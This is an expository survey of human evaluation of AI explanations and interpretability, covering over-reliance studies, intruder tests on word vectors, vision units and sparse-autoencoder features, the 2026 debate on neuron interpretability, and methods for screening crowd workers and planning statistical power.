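Some researchers count over-reliance more strictly, because a person who would have given the same wrong answer alone has not been misled by the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case only if the person's first answer was right and they changed it to match wrong advice. This requires people to answer once before they see the advice, and doing so can change how they behave. Seeing the amounts did no harm only in the third apartment experiment, where people estimated prices first.

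### Do explanations improve joint accuracy?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that most earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used an AI more accurate than its users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Explanations could raise accuracy there by making people agree with the AI more often, but leaving the decision to the AI would have raised it further.

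The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

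People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced the AI. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

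Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught them to be careful.

The researchers also tried explanations that gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low, hoping to make people more careful. When an expert wrote these explanations, 70% of people working on beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the group given the explanations was not significantly more accurate. As in the nutrition study, people's opinions of what helped them were a poor guide to how well they performed.

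### When the explanation is obviously faulty

If people use explanations to judge a model, a bad explanation should make them trust the model less. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this with 1,058 people who guessed a person's age from a photograph. Most of them also saw a model's guess, and some saw a heatmap with it.

The guesses always came from the same good model, but the heatmaps came in three sets. The first set was the model's own and highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. The second set came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photographs altered so that the background brightness depended on the person's age, and it often highlighted the background. The third set highlighted random patches near the edge of the picture.

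| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and the other model's heatmap | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Seeing the model's guess clearly helped people, but heatmaps of any quality made no significant difference. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce this trust, even when the model's guess was far off. Some people noticed the fault but still went along with the model's guess. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

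That decision was reasonable, since the guesses were as good as ever and people had read a description of the model's accuracy. But they might treat the same way a model that really did judge age by the background. The study also does not rule out moderate effects. By its estimates, random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

The ratings at least put the three kinds of heatmap in the right order, although even random patches scored above the middle of the scale. People's average error was 8.0 years with the best heatmap, and it was the same when the researchers made a much simpler change, giving the model a face and the name Pat and describing it as an imperfect teammate.

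### Meta-analyses and studies of clinicians

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 papers. People given an AI's advice with an explanation outperformed people given the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). Among the beer reviewers in Bansal and colleagues' study, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, that would be a gain of about half a percentage point. The gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

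Haag's analysis left out studies in which people predicted a model's output, so it cannot show directly whether gains on prediction tests carry over to real decisions. But it found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to people's decisions, so if a simplified test finds one type far better than another, the difference may matter little in use. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of studies of heatmaps, similarly found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations.

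Most of this evidence comes from people without special training. Results from clinicians are more positive but harder to interpret. In a review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions reported better diagnoses, and 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased trust or confidence. But most of the studies of decisions compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they received help, which can combine the effect of the explanation with that of the AI's answer. In one study, accuracy at neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians received both. In another, emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses.

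A more informative design gives clinicians some wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment like this, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review also reports cases of over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. A simplified task without time pressure could easily fail to reveal this over-reliance.

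Experts' opinions can also differ from their behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label affected neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

### When an explanation can help

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to estimate, before running the full experiment, whether an explanation could improve a decision. They start from the fact that most explanations are computed from the input and the model's output. A perfect reasoner who had both would learn nothing new from such an explanation, so it can only help people use information they would otherwise miss.

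One method first collects people's decisions without explanations. It then estimates how much more accurate an ideal decision-maker could be with both those decisions and the explanations than with the decisions alone. For the beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, the estimated gain was close to zero because people already understood the reviews well. It was much larger for the fake hotel reviews, which people could barely distinguish from real ones.

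The experimental results fit these estimates. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points on the beer and book reviews, and raised it by 7 to 10 points on the hotel reviews. The 7-point gain, however, came from heatmaps that highlighted random words. Random highlights don't indicate whether a review is fake, so people probably improved by agreeing more often with an AI that was far more accurate than they were.

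### Which simplified measures to use

None of these experiments compares enough explanations to establish how well scores on simplified tasks predict scores on real ones. Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared four presentations of a model, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table of tasks and methods. The results still give some reason to prefer certain measures.

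Ratings of trust, preference and usefulness have been the least reliable predictors of real decisions. They reversed between two tasks that used nearly the same explanations, and they rose without a significant gain in accuracy. They may still help forecast whether people will choose to use a system.

Prediction tests should forecast real decisions best when the real task is also to predict the model's output. A loan applicant who wants to know which change would reverse a refusal needs this skill, as does a field worker who has to apply a simple rule from memory. If the task is instead to decide whether to follow the model's advice, a prediction test shows only what people can learn from an explanation when they have to study it.

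The most promising substitute for a real decision is a small version of the same decision, in which people are free to ignore both the AI and its explanation. The questions should have known answers, and the AI should be wrong often enough for researchers to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors in addition to trust and confidence. The comparison group should see the AI's answer and confidence, since Bansal and colleagues found that these already provided most of the benefit. The difference in accuracy between the AI and the participants should be about the same as the difference between the AI and its real users.

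That last condition conflicts with the need for wrong advice. The simulated AI in the nutrition study was wrong about one plate in four, which gave people reason to stay alert. A hospital system might be wrong once in a hundred cases, and its users may stop checking long before its first mistake. A short test is therefore likely to overestimate how many mistakes they would catch.

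## Human tests of single neurons and learned features

To test whether people can understand what the parts of a neural network do, researchers have adapted the odd-one-out test that Chang and colleagues devised for topics. A topic gives each word a probability, and a neuron gives each input a number, its activation. In both cases, a researcher can take the items with the highest values, add one that doesn't belong, and see whether people find it.

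### Dimensions of word vectors

An early use of the test was on word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together. A single dimension of these vectors (one position in the list of numbers) often means nothing to a reader. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) gives the example of a model in which the nearest neighbours of *pear* were *mango*, *plum*, *cranberry*, *blueberry* and *melon*, but the top words on the dimension where *pear* had its largest weight were *action*, *records*, *government*, *record* and *search*.

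They proposed sparse vectors, in which each word has a positive value on a few dimensions and zero on the rest. People describe things in much the same way, mentioning a few facts about dogs but not that dogs have no wheels. Crowd workers found the sparse dimensions much easier to interpret. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted existing vectors into sparse ones and found through word intrusion tests that these were also easier to interpret.

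In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used a neural network for the conversion and tested 300 dimensions of each kind of vector. Workers saw a dimension's four highest-scoring words and an intruder, which ranked in the bottom half of that dimension but in the top tenth of another. Three workers answered each question, and the table shows how often their majority answer was right, compared with 20% for guessing.

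| Starting vectors | Unchanged | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

Workers did little better than guessing on the unchanged vectors. Those vectors do contain information about meaning, since similar words are close together in them, but the information isn't arranged along single dimensions.

On the unchanged GloVe vectors, all three workers chose the same word for 22% of the questions, compared with 4% expected from random guessing, yet the majority answer was right only 23% of the time. Workers probably often agreed on a word that was not the intruder, so agreement alone is poor evidence that a dimension has a meaning.

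The comparison between the two sparse methods somewhat favours SPINE, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using the automatic coherence score from Lau and colleagues but ran the older method with its recommended settings. This difference seems unlikely to explain gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points. They also found that giving SPINE 2,000 or more dimensions made its vectors more interpretable but much less useful for tasks such as classifying text, so a high intrusion score alone is not a good reason to choose a set of vectors. The test still became popular, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the "de facto" evaluation of interpretability for such dimensions.

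### Choosing the image that activates a unit

Networks that process images need a different version of the test. A convolutional network slides many small filters, or units, across an image. Each unit produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place, and its activation is the average over that map. One unit might respond to stripes and another to dogs' ears.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict how strongly an image activates a CNN unit. They ranked photographs by how strongly they activated the unit. Participants saw nine images that activated it strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it least on the other. Two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking, appeared in the middle. Participants chose the one they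 thought activated the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and then learned whether they were right.

Participants never have to name what the unit responds to. The task is closer to a prediction test than word intrusion is, because participants use examples to predict how the unit will respond to a new input.

The researchers wanted to evaluate feature visualisation, a popular method that creates synthetic images by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase a unit's activation. In theory, such an image should be more informative than a photograph because it should contain only what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most strongly will mostly show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the feathers, the beak or the sky matters.

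In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% with photographs. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With no examples they were close to chance, so they could not guess the answer from the two new images alone. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% with synthetic examples and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 64% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs.

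Photographs have an advantage in this test because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this but point out that people usually want to know how a network responds to natural images. Synthetic images might still be better for other purposes, such as forming a hypothesis about feathers to test by editing photographs.

People familiar with such networks did no better than other participants, and units hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. The study had so few participants, however, that it could have missed modest differences. When Borowski and colleagues looked at individual units, they were often surprised that people had found the right image and could not explain how people had done it. A high score therefore shows that the examples contain a usable pattern, but not that anyone can describe it.

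### Nine vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether units in larger and newer networks are easier to understand. Units in larger networks might be, because a network with more units may not need to use one unit for several unrelated patterns.

The study compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on a million images and others on 400 million. It covered 767 units, and more than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers took part. Thirty people judged each unit with each kind of example.

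With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, which was also the network Borowski and colleagues had used. The newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images for every model tested with both. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 10 percentage points between models, which they considered large enough to matter, so smaller differences may exist.

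Scores for single units are much less precise. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of about ±14 points. Researchers can use such data to compare models but should be careful about ranking two units of the same model.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic score to match it, and tried two simple measures themselves. They expected people to do better on units whose activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or that responded to few images. Neither measure reliably predicted people's accuracy.

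Noise in the human scores also limits how strongly any formula can correlate with them. If the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 7 points, even a formula that predicts the true accuracies perfectly would correlate with the measured scores at only about 0.82.

### Intruder tests on learned features

People may find a single neuron hard to understand because it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

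A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units features, or latents, and hope that each will respond to one recognisable thing. SPINE, an early example, applied the method to word vectors.

The usual way to evaluate a feature is to have a language model describe it, then test whether another model can predict from the description where the feature will be active. A bad result may mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the description was poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by adapting word intrusion to short passages. They also object to the assumption that people can understand a feature only if they can put it into words.

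Each question had five passages of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Four activated the feature, with strengths in the same tenth of the feature's range. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Highlighting marked the tokens that activated the feature in the four passages, and random tokens in the intruder.

The researchers themselves were the human judges. On 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, they found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Crowd workers might do worse, because the researchers had designed the test and knew what such features usually look like.

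The highlighting may also have made some questions too easy. Paulo and Belrose note that some features activate on several adjacent tokens. Random highlights in the intruder will usually be scattered, so a judge could sometimes spot the intruder by its pattern of highlights without understanding the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the structure of evaluation data can inflate automatic scores of feature descriptions, and intruder tests need to be checked for similar shortcuts.

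### How machine answers compared

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to several language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with the human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the other four models. Humans usually scored higher than Claude on the same feature, which suggests that Claude was not relying on complicated patterns that people can't see.

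On a subset of 40 features, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Each human score in this subset came from only three to five questions, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.69 may be due to chance. The larger comparison still used only 10 to 20 human answers per feature. That is enough to show that Claude separates clear features from unclear ones about as people do, but it gives little evidence of whether Claude would agree with people on which of two fairly clear features is better.

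They also tried a cheaper method, which works like an automatic version of the image-choice test. A small model turns each passage into a vector. For a new passage *q* that activates the feature, the method computes

Δ = (average cosine similarity of *q* to activating passages) − (average cosine similarity of *q* to non-activating passages).

If the averages are 0.42 and 0.30, Δ is 0.12, and the passage is closer to the group it belongs to. The method repeats this for a non-activating passage, with the groups reversed, and converts many such results into a single score for the feature.

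This score correlated with human intruder accuracy at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude, probably because the vector represents the whole passage, while the feature may depend on one word in it. For example, if a feature is active on the word *not*, its passages can be about anything, so their vectors may have little in common, even though a person would see the highlighted word at once.

### What the strongest examples hide

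Most of these tests use only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. In the standard version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task, the strongly activating examples and new images all came from about the top 200 of more than a million photographs. People can therefore do well by recognising what those photographs have in common, without knowing how the unit responds to the rest.

The researchers therefore made the task harder for two models, a ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on much more data. They kept the same examples but chose less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but people's accuracy dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance with synthetic examples. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and the easiest units in the original task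 did not necessarily stay easy.

The harder task may be unfair, because a unit could respond to one thing at its highest activations and something else at lower ones, in which case the examples would give people no way to answer. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely but does not exclude a gradual one. In any case, someone who explained the unit from its top photographs would make the same mistake as the participants.

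Paulo and Belrose found a much gentler decline in their features. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, where it was still well above chance. The two results are hard to compare because the judges saw different kinds of examples. Paulo and Belrose's judges saw four passages from the same part of the activation range, so they had weak examples to learn from when a question was about weak activations. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants had to infer how the unit would respond at lower activations from examples with the highest activations. Sparse autoencoder features are also inactive on most text, and the weakest tenth includes only passages where the feature is active.

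In another experiment, all five passages activated the same feature, but one, the intruder, did so at a different strength. If a feature only indicated whether something was present, a judge could not tell strong passages from weak ones and would do no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among strong passages 51% of the time, so many features apparently mean something different, or vaguer, when they are only weakly active. It found a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest example of the theme, so the model picked a less clear one instead.

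Intruder tests can also miss gaps in a feature's behaviour. For example, a feature might be active when a text mentions Paris as a tourist destination but not when it mentions the city's courts or football club. If the test used four passages about Paris museums and hotels and an intruder about tax law, a judge would easily spot the intruder and conclude that the feature detects Paris. Using a passage about a Paris court as the intruder would reveal the mistake. Researchers testing topics are usually advised to avoid closely related intruders, which can make a good topic look bad, but here such intruders help to find exactly where the feature stops responding.

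### Are neurons understandable after all?

In 2026, several researchers argued that the original neurons of language models are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others.

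Earlier results were far worse. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, a rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata credits the improvement to better tools and newer models, but the standard of judgment has changed too.

The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls "preliminary audits", and it depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy* later in training, and finally also "do it yourself", which does not contain *iy*. Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew. Someone taking an intruder test without knowing this history might well pick "do it yourself" as the odd one out. The figure also changes with how many weak activations the auditor includes. For strong activations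 in some smaller samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, and describes any single number as a rough guide.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies on automatic judgments. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

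Using random text for comparison makes this test easy, just as an intrusion test is easy when the intruder comes from an unrelated topic. A judge can tell a passage about Colorado from a random one without knowing whether the neuron also fires for Utah. Even a judge with high accuracy can raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

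Tigges and colleagues have a good argument for concentrating on strong activations, which is that the model seems to make little use of weak ones. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by just 2.9%. If this holds generally, top examples leave out less of what matters than Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest.

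It may not hold equally well for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. The Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons for each token. The largest model needed the smallest share but the most neurons, about 286,000 per token, compared with 14,000 in the smallest model. Even a person who could understand each of those neurons separately might not be able to follow what they do together.

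In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated things on different texts.

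One of their examples shows that people's ability to interpret a neuron can depend on what evidence they see. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word *John* in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. People who saw only the passages would probably find no theme, and the neuron would fail an intruder test, but they could understand it immediately if they also saw the word it promotes. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention *John*.

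The older tests show only inputs, so low scores on them may underestimate how understandable neurons are. But neither an informal audit nor a judge model's accuracy against random text can replace a test in which people who don't know the expected answer judge weak activations and close alternatives as well as strong activations. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai was preparing a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

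## Recruiting crowd workers and checking their answers

The score from a crowd study depends on the workers as well as the model. Suppose attentive people find a topic model's intruder words 80% of the time. If one worker in ten clicks at random on lists of six words, the measured accuracy drops to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.74. The three topic models that Hoyle and colleagues compared all scored between 0.7 and 0.8, so a few careless workers could change a ranking if they judged only one model's topics. Having the same workers judge every model reduces this risk, because carelessness then lowers all the scores by similar amounts.

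### Who takes part

Most researchers start with the filters a platform offers. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) required workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to have at least 10,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 98% and a location in the United States or Britain. *Style Over Substance* (2023) used similar filters and also limited each worker to 20 judgments, so that no one person's habits could dominate the results.

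An approval rate shows only that earlier employers accepted someone's work. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on Prolific and MTurk and required an approval rate above 98% on both. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the MTurk participants of using AI to write answers. The Association for Psychological Science's article *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker numbers, and a buyer presumably gets the approval record too. The article also reports that many apparent bots were people abroad who knew little English. People with so little English can't reliably say which of six English words doesn't belong.

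A qualification test checks for the skill itself. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) gave applicants five questions on each of three clear statements and hired only those who answered all fifteen correctly. A rule this strict rejects many careful people, since someone who gets each question right 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of getting all fifteen right. The rule also favours people who share the researcher's view of the answers, which can raise agreement without making the task clearer.

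### What workers are told

For word intrusion, Hoyle and colleagues followed Chang and colleagues in telling workers to judge words by meaning, not spelling. Given *apple, apricot, anvils, peach*, workers should pick *anvils*, the only word that isn't a fruit. A harder example listed five internal computer parts and *USB key*. All six terms relate to computers, so workers had to look for the narrowest category that fits all but one.

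The rating instructions were more lenient. One sample list for the top rating had nine terms about art plus *fossils*. Workers had thus learned to overlook an odd word when rating a topic, although the same word could sharply lower the topic's intrusion score. This may partly explain why the two tasks gave different results for topics such as the one about death notices that included *board_of_directors*.

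### What each check catches

A planted easy item is a question that any attentive person should get right, such as picking the obvious intruder from a list that also contains five animals. Suppose a study includes three of these items, and attentive workers get each one right 95% of the time. Dismissing everyone who misses any of them removes 99.5% of workers who click at random, but also 14% of attentive workers. Allowing one mistake still removes 93% of random clickers, but less than 1% of attentive workers.

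Deliberately bad topics can help catch workers who call every topic coherent, which easy items don't do. Hoyle and colleagues added sixteen to their rating task, made of random words from other models' topics. But Morstatter and Liu found that honest people often see themes in random words, so it is safer to compare each worker's ratings of the bad topics with other workers' ratings than to expect the lowest rating every time.

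*Preconditioned Visual Language Inference with Weak Supervision* (2023) used two broken questions to qualify workers, one with a missing image and one with gibberish for text. Workers were supposed to notice the fault instead of judging the item, and someone clicking without looking would miss it.

Discarding answers that fall below a minimum completion time removes workers who don't read, but also removes fast readers. *Style Over Substance* instead made everyone wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer. Workers then gain nothing by rushing, though they can still look at something else while they wait.

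A familiarity question identifies people who lack the vocabulary. Hoyle and colleagues let workers say that they didn't know most of the words but could still answer confidently, which distinguishes them from people who were only guessing. Discarding the answers of people who don't know the words can make a model look better than it is, since obscure words may be what makes its topics hard to use. It also leaves the most obscure topics with the fewest answers. For the neural model D-VAE, it would remove about 30% of the answers.

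Researchers should set the rules for excluding workers before they see any results, and should not screen workers on the questions used to score the models. Excluding workers who missed many intruders on those questions would raise every model's score, because the remaining workers would be those who had found them.

### How many answers are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one system to another. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time.

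When a small sample does detect a difference, it also overestimates its size. With 25 people, a preference is significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the same system. If 65% of all people actually prefer one system, every significant result in favor of that system will therefore overstate its lead.

Card and colleagues reviewed 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. Most of the studies collected three ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. In simulations based on typical data, three workers and 100 items were too few to detect a difference between models reliably unless it was at least a fifth of the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 3, that is 0.4 points, more than the whole range of average ratings in Hoyle and colleagues' study. Card and colleagues used ratings of generated text,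 so the threshold for topics may differ.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which only 23% of papers on text generation reported a statistical significance analysis. It also cites a suggestion that automatic scores may be more reliable than human judgments when there are too few judgments, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a small crowd study as the standard.

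For word intrusion, the power to distinguish an accuracy of 0.75 from one of 0.80 is approximately

Φ( (0.80 − 0.75) / √(0.75 × 0.25/n + 0.80 × 0.20/n) − 1.645 ).

Here n is the number of answers per model, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 is the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test. The results below are for 50 topics per model.

| Workers per topic | Answers per model | Power |
|---|---|---|
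| 8 | 400 | 0.52 |
| 15 | 750 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 900 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 0.91 |

A study with eight workers, the number Chang and colleagues used, would miss the difference about half the time. Researchers commonly aim for a power of at least 0.80, which takes 18 workers here. Hoyle and colleagues aimed for 0.90, which in their simulation required 25 workers on word intrusion, more than the minimum of 15 they adopted.

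### Why repeated answers count for less

The formula assumes that the 750 answers are independent. But fifteen people who judge the same topic all see much the same words, and most of them will fail if the topic is jumbled. A sixteenth answer about that topic would add little information about the model's other topics.

Suppose the true accuracy varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 50 topics per model and 15 workers per topic, a test that allows for this variation has a power of about 0.30 instead of 0.75. Even unlimited workers would raise the power only to about 0.35, because one model's 50 topics may be better by chance. Spreading the same 750 answers over 150 topics, with five workers each, would raise it to about 0.51. Researchers can get more topics by fitting each model several times, although some topics will be nearly the same each time.

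This loss of power matters for claims about a kind of model, such as LDA. Someone who is only choosing between two fitted models can ignore it, because the models' topics won't change.

A mixed-effects model, which Card and colleagues recommend, takes both topics and workers into account. For word intrusion, it could be

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × (1 for model B, 0 for model A) + topic effect + worker effect.

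The number b is the difference between the two models. Each topic and each worker has its own effect, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the researcher estimates the spread of both distributions from the data. If topics vary widely, the estimate of b is less certain. The worker effects also adjust for which workers judged which topics. This matters in a study like Hoyle and colleagues', where each person saw only a quarter of the questions and a topic could get unusually weak judges by chance.

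To plan such a study, a researcher guesses the spreads, perhaps from a pilot, and uses them to simulate thousands of datasets. The power is the share of datasets in which the planned test detects the difference in the right direction. A simulation that treats all workers as identical tends to overestimate power. Earlier papers often help little with these guesses, since 34% of the experiments that Card and colleagues reviewed didn't even report the number of ratings per item.

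### Combining answers

Combining several people's answers reduces mistakes that differ from person to person. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority will be right 84% of the time. With fifteen people, it will be right 95% of the time. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues made crowd work popular in language research by showing that combined answers from non-experts could match the quality of experts' answers. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most people make, however many take part.

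A majority vote also discards information. It gives the same result whether 8 of 15 workers found a topic's intruder or all 15 did, so the share of correct answers is usually more useful. An average rating can hide disagreement. A topic that half the workers rate 1 and half rate 3 has the same average as one that everyone rates 2. Researchers can show the difference by also reporting the spread of the ratings.

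### Reading low agreement

When people disagree about only a few items, the items themselves are probably the cause. Word intrusion tests use this disagreement to detect jumbled topics, for which people should choose different words as the intruder. A researcher who removed items with low agreement as unreliable would remove the worst topics.

Disagreement across nearly all items suggests a vague task. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), workers who had passed a reading test rated stories after seeing two scored examples. They disagreed widely, which the researchers blamed on the lack of detailed training and of standard scores to compare with. Even a task that looks concrete can be vague. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers rated survey answers on three five-point scales. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for how likely an answer was to be AI-written, 0.63 for its polish and 0.47 for its level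 of detail, although Xu and Malkin had considered polish and detail more objective.

Real differences between people show up as disagreement between groups. People who knew the words in the topic about fungi rated it higher than people who didn't, and a single average describes neither group well. When no such groups are apparent, the researcher can ask the same people again later. They were probably guessing if their answers change at random, and the disagreement is more likely to be real if their answers stay the same.

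### Crowd workers and experts

Adding more workers doesn't help if none of them has the necessary skill. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes an experiment from Karpinska and colleagues' *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), in which MTurk workers and English teachers rated stories written by people and stories written by a language model. When they rated the two sets separately, the workers showed no preference for the human stories, but the teachers still clearly preferred them. One possible reason is that the workers adjusted their standards to the stories they were reading, while the teachers, who had marked many essays, kept theirs fixed.

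For the 2023 paper, three other teachers rated a random mix of 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model. They clearly preferred the human stories on every quality except grammar, where only two of the three rated them higher.

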